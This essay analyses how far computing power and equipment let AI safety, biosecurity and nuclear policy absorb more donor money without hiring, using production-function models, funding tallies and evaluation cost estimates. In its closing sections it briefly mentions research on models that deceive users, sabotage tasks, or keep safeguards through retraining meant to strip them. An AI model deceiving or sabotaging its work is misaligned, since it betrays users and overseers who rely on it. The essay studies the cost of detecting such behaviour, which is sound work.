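# How far computing power and laboratory equipment let AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy use more money without more researchers

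## What research money buys and what limits its use

Research money pays for people's time and for the things they work with. The mix varies by field and affects how fast a field can grow when donors offer it more. Suppose two organizations each employ 20 researchers, at a full cost of $250,000 a year per researcher, and each receives an extra $10 million to spend in the coming year. One is a policy institute with little to buy except staff time. Good candidates are scarce and take months to recruit, so it hires five people for $1.25 million and ends the year with $8.75 million unspent. The other runs experiments on AI models and already spends as much on computing as on salaries. It also hires five people, but it spends the remaining $8.75 million on computing, which raises its experiment budget from $250,000 to $550,000 per researcher.

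Whether it spent the gift well depends on what was limiting the researchers. If they had been waiting for computers, doubling each researcher's computing power may have been the best purchase available. If they lacked ideas worth testing or time to read the results, most of the $8.75 million bought very little.

Labor means the working time of researchers, engineers, technicians and other staff. Capital means everything else that research money buys: equipment, buildings, computing, data, and consumables, which are supplies that each experiment uses up, such as reagents. This definition of capital is broader than an accountant's, which would treat rented computing or reagents as ordinary expenses, but it is more useful for asking whether a field can grow faster than it can hire. The capital share is the fraction of a budget that goes to capital. It is close to zero at the policy institute,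 while at the AI organization it rose from 50 percent before the gift to about 69 percent after.

Equipment also has yearly running costs, including staff, power, maintenance and consumables. A one-off gift can therefore buy a machine that nobody can afford to run the following year. Because running costs include staff, a field that buys equipment usually still has to hire people.

Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money a field can spend in a given period while the last dollar still does enough good to be worth giving. It matters now because donors may soon have much more to give. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI companies to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The projection covers all causes and depended on Anthropic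 and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Even a small share of the $40 billion would be large compared with what the fields below receive.

### Spending money and spending it well

Nearly any field can spend more if funders don't care what the money buys. In 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation, organized a consortium of donors for work on nuclear dangers. The foundation announced in January 2026 that the consortium's first call had drawn nearly 500 applications, and that the consortium had chosen 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, or about $450,000 each on average. If every applicant had wanted that much, the requests would have totaled more than $200 million.

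That sum shows roughly how much people in and around the field would try to spend. It is a poor guide to how much they could use well, because some of the losing proposals were presumably weak and others would have needed staff who were already busy. The $5.44 million isn't the limit on useful spending either, since the founding donors had pledged only up to $10.2 million and could not have paid for every good proposal.

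A funder's bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar that the funder will accept, separates the two quantities. The bar can be quite high. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, the head of its work on these two fields expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for bigger priorities. A donor with a lower bar would find more absorptive capacity in the same field in the same year.

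A field can produce excellent results with small sums and still have very little room for large ones. During the 2015 negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, private foundations paid for experts to hold unofficial talks, some of them over dinners in Geneva. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* credits those talks with helping to bring the parties closer to a deal. The article urges grantmakers to fund this kind of work, so its claim deserves some caution. If it is even partly right, the talks achieved a lot for the money, but ten times the money would not have bought ten times as many useful talks.

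Returns can also differ between donors. Coefficient Giving rates the AI safety gifts it typically recommends to outside donors as 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. One reason it gives is that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some organizations and areas, which leaves good opportunities open to others. This explanation is plausible, but the exact multiple warrants caution because Coefficient Giving is recruiting those outside donors.

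A commenter in *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, would give very little additional philanthropic money to experiments that need computing power. The commenter argues that AI companies already run many of these experiments, and that they cannot address a "sharp left turn", a hypothesized sudden jump in an AI system's abilities after which earlier safety methods stop working. On this view, AI safety could spend a great deal on computing but put little of that money to good use. The same commenter remarks that staff usually cost far more than $10,000 of computing, so a bill of that size would rarely determine whether a project is worth doing. That seems right for small projects, but it doesn't address projects whose computing costs as much as their staff.

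### Research equipment and protective equipment

A computing cluster is research capital. It does good only through what researchers learn with it, so its value depends on having people to design and interpret experiments. A stockpile of respirators for hospital staff and power-plant workers is protective capital, because the equipment protects people directly, without requiring a discovery. It still needs a warehouse, some upkeep and a plan for handing out the respirators.

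A second computing cluster may stand idle if the same 20 researchers have to use it, but a second warehouse of respirators can protect about as many people as the first, until everyone who needs a mask has one. Spending on protective capital such as respirators can therefore grow far beyond any research budget without a single new researcher. The argument for buying it rests on the belief that some attacks or accidents will happen despite every effort to prevent them. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* makes that argument for engineered pathogens and calls for several layers of defense in case prevention fails.

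Some purchases serve both research and protection. A network that sequences wastewater, for example, gives researchers data and can also warn of an outbreak. So when people say, as they often do, that biosecurity "needs infrastructure", they may mean laboratories, protection or both, and how much hiring the money requires depends on which they mean.

### What the researchers do

AI safety is the attempt to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Technical researchers mostly do a programmer's work. They write code that trains or queries a model, run it, read the output, look inside the model for the cause of some behavior, and repeat the test with one thing changed. Others in the field draft proposed rules, study what companies do and talk to officials, without working with models themselves.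 *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff did technical work in 2025 and about 500 did non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If those estimates are roughly right, the view that AI safety can use more money by buying computing power applies directly to little more than half of the people in the field.

Biosecurity covers the prevention, detection and containment of dangerous outbreaks. People in the field worry most about deliberate or engineered ones. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* gives the examples of AI-designed viruses and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. Some of the work happens in wet labs, where people handle biological or chemical material and might spend a week measuring how well a filter or lamp removes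 microbes from the air. Some involves metagenomic sequencing, which is reading all the genetic material in a sample to find pathogens that nobody was looking for. Other staff work at desks, analyzing the sequences, writing software that checks orders for synthetic DNA, or advising governments.

Nuclear policy researchers read, write, travel and hold meetings, so their main costs apart from salaries are flights and rooms. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes the contribution of independent organizations as policy research, analysis and engagement. According to its annual report (NTI, 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, worked with two research institutions in 2025 to convene former senior officials from both American parties, who helped prepare a strategy against the spread of nuclear weapons. A December 2025 grant, listed in Carnegie Corporation of New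 York's *Council on Strategic Risks* (2025), supports a year-long project to bring diplomats, scientists and verification experts together to discuss the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

### How much each field receives

Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, publishes the fullest recent tally of AI safety funding, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on November 1. The tally's 13 rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals cover philanthropic funders and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some dollars appear twice because large foundations give to smaller grantmakers, which pass the money on. Several entries are guesses, including the second largest for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its grants in this area. *Announcing Trace* introduced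 a database in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, also based partly on estimates.

There is no equally broad and current tally of biosecurity funding that uses a comparable definition. The best recent figure covers one funder, Coefficient Giving, which made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants between January and about September 2026. The total would be many times larger if it included vaccine development and routine disease surveillance, and larger still if it included government spending.

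The nuclear figure is older. Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues was $27.2 million in 2021, down from $83.7 million in 2018, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that draws on Candid's Peace and Security Funding Map. The related index from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group counts grants by private foundations, public charities and community foundations, with nuclear issues as one of 24 categories. The MacArthur Foundation put $100 million into the field between 2015 and 2020, then made $30 million of final grants for 2021 to 2023 and left. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York wrote in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* that support for policy research and new experts had dwindled. Carnegie's nuclear program has awarded just over $160 million since 1983, not adjusted for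 inflation. Coefficient Giving approved about as much in 2026 for a single new AI safety organization, Resolution.

Comparing $1.85 billion with $150 million and $27.2 million would be misleading, because one is a forecast for a whole year from many funders, another covers part of a year from one funder, and the nuclear total is five years old. All three leave out most government spending, a serious omission particularly for biosecurity and nuclear security. Grants that run for several years also inflate the total for the year in which a funder approves them. For example, Coefficient Giving's recent support for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, comes to more than $70 million over two years.

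Gifts in kind make it even harder to count spending by field. The British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies are contributing credits and access to their models, which the laboratory cannot spend on salaries, and the whole project could be counted under either AI safety or biosecurity. Manifund's table also excludes a promise by the chipmaker Nvidia to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

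A single funder's accounts allow a somewhat fairer comparison. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses one method to sort the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, about $34 million, and assigns 86 percent to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. These shares reflect the priorities of one fund, which exists largely to reduce risks from AI, and cannot be taken to represent funding across the fields.

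Coefficient Giving is much larger, and its own figures show the change over time:

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | more than $150 million by about September |

Estimates of AI safety funding depend on what is counted, even for a single funder. Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million for AI safety in 2025, but Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists omit some grants and change as the funder adds or reclassifies others.

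Over two years, the AI commitments will have grown about sixfold if the forecast holds, and the biosecurity grants had already grown fivefold with months of 2026 left. A large funder therefore kept finding proposals that met its standard for funding in both fields. The totals are not broken down into equipment, pay and new organizations, and they count money promised, which grantees may take years to turn into work.

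Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget more for computing, so that they can carry out important technical research, and for higher salaries, so that they can compete for the best candidates. Both let an organization spend more without adding staff. More computing lets each researcher run more experiments, but higher pay adds working hours to the field only if it attracts or keeps people who would otherwise work elsewhere.

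## When equipment can stand in for researchers

When an organization buys more computing for the same staff, the gain in output depends on the capital share and on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists combine the two in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

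F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is a field's research output in a year, K is the capital it uses and L is the working time of its staff. Gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of capital, the cheapest way to produce the same output uses about σ percent more capital per hour of work. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like microscopes and their users. Rho (ρ) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short, and the outer exponent, 1/ρ, makes output double when both inputs double. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where ρ is zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

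Suppose a field cannot hire, so L stays fixed while K grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling of (1−γ)^(1/ρ) × L. With inputs and output both set to 1 at the start and γ = 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting output for σ = 0.5 and 16 times for σ = 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, but it can still grow very slowly. With γ = 0.05 and σ = 1, a field would need about a million times as much capital to double its output.

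### A worked example

Two hypothetical fields each spend $100 million a year, and both budgets rise to $550 million. The number of researchers and their wages stay fixed, so all the new money buys capital. In the first field, capital starts at half the budget and grows tenfold, from $50 million to $500 million. In the second, it starts at 5 percent and grows 91-fold, from $5 million to $455 million. If each field started with the cheapest mix of researchers and capital for its output, γ equals the initial capital share.

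| Initial capital share | σ | Output multiplied by | Output per dollar, compared with the start | Extra spending before another dollar adds only half as much as at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.33 | 79% | no limit |
| 50% | 1 | 3.16 | 57% | $150 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.82 | 33% | $41 million |
| 5% | 2 | 2.04 | 37% | $17 million |
| 5% | 1 | 1.25 | 23% | $5.4 million |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 19% | $2.2 million |

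Output per dollar falls in all six cases. A field that expanded staff and equipment together would keep output per dollar constant, because 5.5 times as much of both inputs gives 5.5 times the output. If all the new money goes to equipment, each researcher has more equipment to use, and each addition helps less than the one before. The purchases may still be worthwhile if the field's output per dollar started well above the funder's minimum.

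The last column shows each field's absorptive capacity for a funder who would accept returns as low as half the starting return. At σ = 2, the return in the field with half its budget in capital never falls that far, because the value of another dollar levels off just above half its starting value. At σ = 0.5, the return in the field with 5 percent of its budget in capital falls to half after $2.2 million.

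The capital share determines how much the first purchases raise output. One percent more capital raises output by about 0.5 percent in the first field and 0.05 percent in the second, whatever σ is. The elasticity determines how quickly further purchases add less, so it matters mainly for large increases. If each field only doubled its capital, output would rise by 33 to 46 percent in the first and by 3 to 4 percent in the second across the same three values of σ. For a modest grant, a funder learns more from the grantee's budget, which shows the capital share, than from any estimate of the elasticity.

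The budget is a good guide only if the organization chose its mix of inputs well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An organization that minimizes costs divides its spending so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same output. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more of it. A nonprofit that is short of computing because its grants don't cover it would gain more from a first purchase than its capital share suggests, while one that already has more free computing credits than it can use would gain less.

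Actual capital shares vary widely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that leading AI companies spend 59 to 75 percent of their research money on computing. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, calculate a capital share of about 20 percent for American research and development organizations, against 45 percent for the US economy. They count as capital's share whatever part of an organization's value added does not go to employees. Value added excludes supplies and services bought from other firms, so counting reagents and rented computing as capital would give a higher share.

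### Evidence from AI companies

The elasticity is harder to find than the capital share because accounts don't record it. Estimates from other industries mostly fall below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) cites a range equivalent to σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of only about two, so they are a poor guide to a tenfold increase in capital, let alone a 91-fold one.

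They also tend to cover short periods. Davidson reports the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that substitution gets easier with time, because people reorganize their work around whichever input has become plentiful. A laboratory whose computing budget grows tenfold in one year may waste much of it, but if the same growth takes five years, the laboratory can write software to run and check experiments automatically.

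Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this elasticity for research at leading AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more computing power, meaning that labor grows while capital stays fixed. Donors to a field that cannot hire face the reverse case, but the same elasticity applies.

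Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of computing and staff, then compare changes in computing per employee with changes in the price of computing relative to pay. This method doesn't require a measure of research output. When the input is computing, they estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, if pay doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee.

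They then replaced computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments close in size to the training runs that produce its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

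The two results differ because computing became cheaper relative to researchers, while experiments near the size of the largest training runs became more expensive. As computing became far cheaper, its share of the companies' costs rose, which means they were substituting it for researchers. But the largest training runs grew even faster than the price of computing fell, so an experiment near that size became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace them.

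Both estimates rest on a rough assumption about research computing, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. A press report said that OpenAI's research computing cost a third as much as its training computing in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Because they define the number of near-frontier experiments by this ratio, the assumption holds that number constant, which they acknowledge could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation they fit, so the very close fit they report is not strong evidence for the near-frontier version.

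Later figures look quite different from one to three. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of research and development computing spending at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each dollar on final runs, the three companies spent roughly $9, $3 and $7 respectively on other research computing, which includes making synthetic training data and training models they never released. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be affected, because the method allows for lasting differences between companies. The results could be wrong if the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and a single estimate per company can't show whether it did.

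The estimated elasticity for plain computing also varies with the data and method. Whitfill and Wu get 1.49 using only data from 2020 onward, with a margin of error that includes 1. With a different calculation of computing prices they get 0.89, which would make computing and researchers complements rather than substitutes. An elasticity this close to 1 makes little difference to funders, whichever side it falls on. At 0.89, a field with half its budget in capital would have a ceiling more than 300 times its starting output, and a tenfold increase in capital would multiply output by 2.9, compared with 3.16 at an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity were near zero, however, extra experiments would be almost worthless without extra people.

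The view that large experiments are essential has some independent support. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and confirm. Davidson doubts that large experiments limit progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers may also be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

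In the CES formula, an elasticity well below 1 caps what more computing can achieve with a fixed staff, just as it caps what more people can achieve with fixed computing. A commenter on Davidson's article argues that the elasticity is unlikely to be that low. The computing available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold over 13 years, while the labor on leading AI research grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have cut computing's share of their budgets as chips got cheaper. Instead, they have raised it. Davidson accepts this as a good argument against strong complementarity between labor and plain computing, but finds it weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of large experiments never grew at that rate.

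Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare the results. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A funder could ask a grantee the same questions. The answers would roughly show how much a modest purchase would help, but they wouldn't reveal the elasticity of substitution (σ). With half the budget in capital, doubling the computing raises output by 46 percent at σ = 2 and 33 percent at σ = 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart.

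All of this evidence comes from companies trying to make AI systems more capable, and safety research may differ. Someone who tests whether a model deceives its users can usually start from an existing model, so tests need not become more expensive as the largest training runs do, which would favor the higher elasticity. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and deciding whether an answer was deceptive can take a person hours, while reading a benchmark score takes seconds. The method also requires organizations to choose the mix of researchers and computing power that is cheapest at market prices, and safety nonprofits may not do so because they receive donated credits and restricted grants.

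### Tasks that only people can do

Newer models divide research into tasks and ask which of them AI systems can perform. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adapts a model of automation across the whole economy to AI research. Computing pays for AI systems that work alongside people on a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between them that is below 1. If L is the number of researchers, then even with unlimited computing, research output cannot exceed

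L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose σ = 0, so that research needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI systems can do half of the tasks. With enough computing they do all of that half, and the researchers move to the other half, where each task gets twice as much human time. Output doubles, and more computing can't raise it further because the researchers' tasks still limit it. With a higher σ, extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for limited work on the others, so the ceiling rises. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is 1.8 times the output of the researchers alone if AI can do a fifth of the tasks, 5.9 times if it can do half, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths.

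In this model, AI systems take over more tasks as they improve, which raises the ceiling on output. Useful spending on computing can therefore grow even if prices and staff stay the same. Using timed software and research tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task an AI system can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that had still needed people. But total output also cannot exceed the combined effort of the people and the AI systems, so reaching the higher ceiling still requires paying for the computing that runs those systems. If AI could take over only a fifth of a policy institute's work, the institute couldn't double its output at σ = 0.61, however large its computing budget.

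These ceilings depend on a weakly supported number. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from another model of AI automation and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli's model also includes the computing that runs AI systems as researchers but not the computing for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. A shortage of experiments could therefore hold output well below the ceiling. Tadepalli also describes a related model by Cunningham and Shetty, in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. That model assumes AI labor is plentiful, so the height is the only limit.

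### When money for researchers becomes higher pay

The analysis so far has assumed fixed wages. In practice, when a field has more salary money than qualified people to hire, its organizations bid against one another, and part of the money goes to higher pay for people who already work there. How much depends on the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage increase in researchers that follows a 1 percent increase in pay. If that elasticity is e, about e/(1+e) of a small increase in payroll adds researchers and the rest raises pay. At e = 1 the split is even. At e = 0.14, a payroll 10 percent larger pays for about 1.2 percent more researchers, each paid 8.7 percent more.

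The 0.14 figure comes from *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American patents from 1970 to 2019. When the market value of patents in a research field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by 0.14 percent. The response weakened from 0.17 percent before 1996 to 0.07 percent afterward. The value of a patent is only a rough stand-in for an inventor's pay, so the split above is an illustration, not a forecast for any field.

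Most research and development spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. In the classic study, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on wages and found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientific staff, particularly in defense-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how much research the spending produced may therefore have been 30 to 50 percent too high.

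New funding can also raise pay at employers that don't receive it. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the paper, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that received no federal money but had to pay their electrical engineers more because of it. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, saw no such increase. Pay therefore rose mainly for people whose skills the new money put in demand. A donor who expands one AI safety organization may likewise raise costs at several others.

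Tax incentives can raise pay as well. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of the wages of research staff. A 1 percent increase in the fraction covered raised those wages by 0.2 percent in the short run and 0.24 percent in the long run. Tavakoli (2024), in *R&D Expenditures, Rents, and Wage Inequality*, found that a Canadian tax credit led research-intensive firms to spend substantially more on research and pay higher wages. Higher wages after a subsidy therefore don't prove that the money failed to buy research.

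Some later studies find that much less of the funding goes into higher pay. *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013) examined 25 wealthy countries and found that research employment responded to tax subsidies slightly more strongly than earlier studies had found for research spending. If the subsidies had mostly raised wages, employment would have responded less than spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in defense budgets to isolate the effect of government research money on 26 industries across wealthy countries and on French firms. A 10 percent increase in government funding led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research, or 5 to 6 percent in another version of the paper. Research employment rose, and wages increased only a little.

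These results may differ from Goolsbee's because an industry can recruit from other industries and countries, while an aeronautical engineer takes years to train. AI safety can recruit from a large pool of software engineers and machine-learning researchers, so it might get more new staff for its money than Goolsbee's defense fields did. But it has to compete with AI companies for them, and a field that needs people with decades of experience in arms control has far fewer candidates to recruit.

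The supply of researchers also responds to funding with a delay, as students enter a field where funding has grown. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of funding from unexpected differences between what the US Department of Energy requested for each energy technology and what Congress approved. Its early results show that 10 percent more accumulated funding leads to roughly 2 to 4 percent more doctoral dissertations on the technology, at a cost of $3 million to $6 million per dissertation. That money paid for research as well as training, so the figure isn't the cost of a new scientist, but the results suggest that funding alone is a slow and expensive way to enlarge a field.

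Buying equipment doesn't entirely avoid the competition for staff, because equipment makes each researcher more productive. In the worked example, after the field with half its budget in capital increases that capital tenfold, an additional researcher would add 2.1 to 3.3 times as much output as before, depending on σ. Organizations with new computing clusters therefore have good reason to offer higher salaries, and if no new people enter the field, some of the next budget will go to raises for existing researchers.

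## Computing power for AI safety experiments

Safety researchers use AI chips mainly to retrain models, to record what happens inside them and to test them on long tasks. A single run often costs only a few dollars, but researchers usually have to repeat it with other models, settings and random starting points to answer a question, which can raise the total to tens of thousands of dollars. Researchers who don't own chips rent them by the hour or pay an AI company for the text its model processes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) bases its cost estimates on a rent of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

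### Retraining models

Researchers retrain a model to create a behavior they want to study or to remove one they consider dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several such experiments. One would train a model in defensive cybersecurity skills, then measure how much better it also became at attacking. Another would build safeguards into a model and test whether they survive further training meant to remove them.

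Fellows in a research program run by Anthropic had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model acquired the preference, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Testing a condition like that takes many training runs. Four base models make 16 possible pairings of first and second model, and testing five preferences three times in each pairing would take 240 runs.

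The cost of one run depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the training text. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 29 chip-hours and costs $73, so 240 runs cost about $17,500. With a model of 8 billion parameters, they would cost $2,000. Failed runs, data preparation and testing each finished model add to these costs.

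Training from scratch costs far more because it needs much more text. To test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, a researcher might train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, each version would cost about $36,000.

The cost of repeated training runs adds up on The Well, a physics benchmark. Hugging Face calculates that evaluating one new type of model on it requires training the model 80 times, for 12 hours each time on one H100. At $30 per run, the whole evaluation costs $2,400.

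### Recording internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers record these numbers, look for patterns that correspond to ideas or steps of reasoning, then change the numbers to see whether the output changes as they predicted. Some Anthropic fellows released software that draws a partial map of the steps a model took to reach a particular output, so others can test hypotheses this way.

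Running a model over text takes about a third as much arithmetic as training it on the same text, but recording the model's internal activations takes a lot of storage. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 262 kilobytes per token, or 26 terabytes for 100 million tokens. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer produces 131 terabytes for the same text. The cost therefore grows with the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of layers recorded. Researchers often also train additional networks to find patterns in the recordings, which adds to the cost.

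Budgets give a rough upper limit on the computing such a project uses. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing over four months, or about $60,000 in all. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, $15,000 would run eight of them around the clock for a month.

### Testing models on long tasks

The best-documented costs are for evaluations of agents, models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covers 242 agent evaluations from the same leaderboard. They cost about $46,000 in total, and putting one agent through eight sets of tasks cost a median of about $800.

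Longer tasks cost much more. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that one full evaluation costs about $9,500, including about $1,300 for another model to grade the results. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that in software and cybersecurity, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work.

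The bill for an evaluation is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

At $1 per million tokens, running 100 tasks with 10 attempts each and 10 million tokens per attempt costs $10,000, or $10 per attempt. Recent cybersecurity tests had a similar cost per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts that could use up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Any attempt that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million.

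The price can change the total more than anything else in the formula. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $16 per million tokens. At that price, the same evaluation would cost $160,000. Part of the difference comes from the choice of model. Hugging Face compares a model that charges $15 per million input tokens with one that charges 10 cents. Long attempts may also cost less per token because an agent repeatedly rereads its own earlier work, and many providers discount text their model has already processed.

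### What ten times the money buys

If the team in this example received $100,000 instead of $10,000, it could make more attempts at each task, write more tasks, test more models or allow longer attempts.

More attempts give a more precise success rate. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many make it about 3.2 times narrower, and halving it costs four times as much. This rule applies fully only if the team cares about those 100 tasks alone. If the tasks are a sample of a broader type of work, the result also depends on which tasks happened to be in the sample, and repeating them does nothing about that. The standard error, a measure of how far the result is likely to be from the true average, is then

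√(B²/T + W²/(T × k))

T is the number of tasks, and k is the number of attempts at each. B measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and W measures how much the result of a single attempt varies by chance. If a model succeeds half the time on average and B is 30 percentage points, W is 40 points. The table uses those values, and each margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, which gives the usual 95 percent range.

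| Use of the tenfold budget | What the team gains |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts per task instead of 10 | Margin of error for these 100 tasks falls from 2.5 to 0.8 points, but for this type of work in general only from 6.4 to 5.9 |
| 1,000 tasks instead of 100 | Margin of error for this type of work in general falls from 6.4 to 2.0 points |
| Ten models instead of one | A comparison of ten models, each with the original margins |
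| 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million | Results on tasks several times as long |

Adding new tasks improves the general estimate far more than repeating existing ones, but someone has to write and check 900 new tasks. Buying computing power to run more attempts at the existing tasks takes no extra staff time, but it reduces the error by only half a point. Computing power and researchers are therefore complements here.

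Repetition is more valuable when researchers are looking for rare behavior. If a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will probably miss it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no sabotage, which cost $30,000 at $10 each. Ten times the money lowers the limit tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, whereas the square-root rule would give only about a threefold improvement. Repeated attempts also show how consistent an agent is. Hugging Face cites a test in which agents succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single attempt, but only 25 percent when they had to succeed in all eight attempts. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

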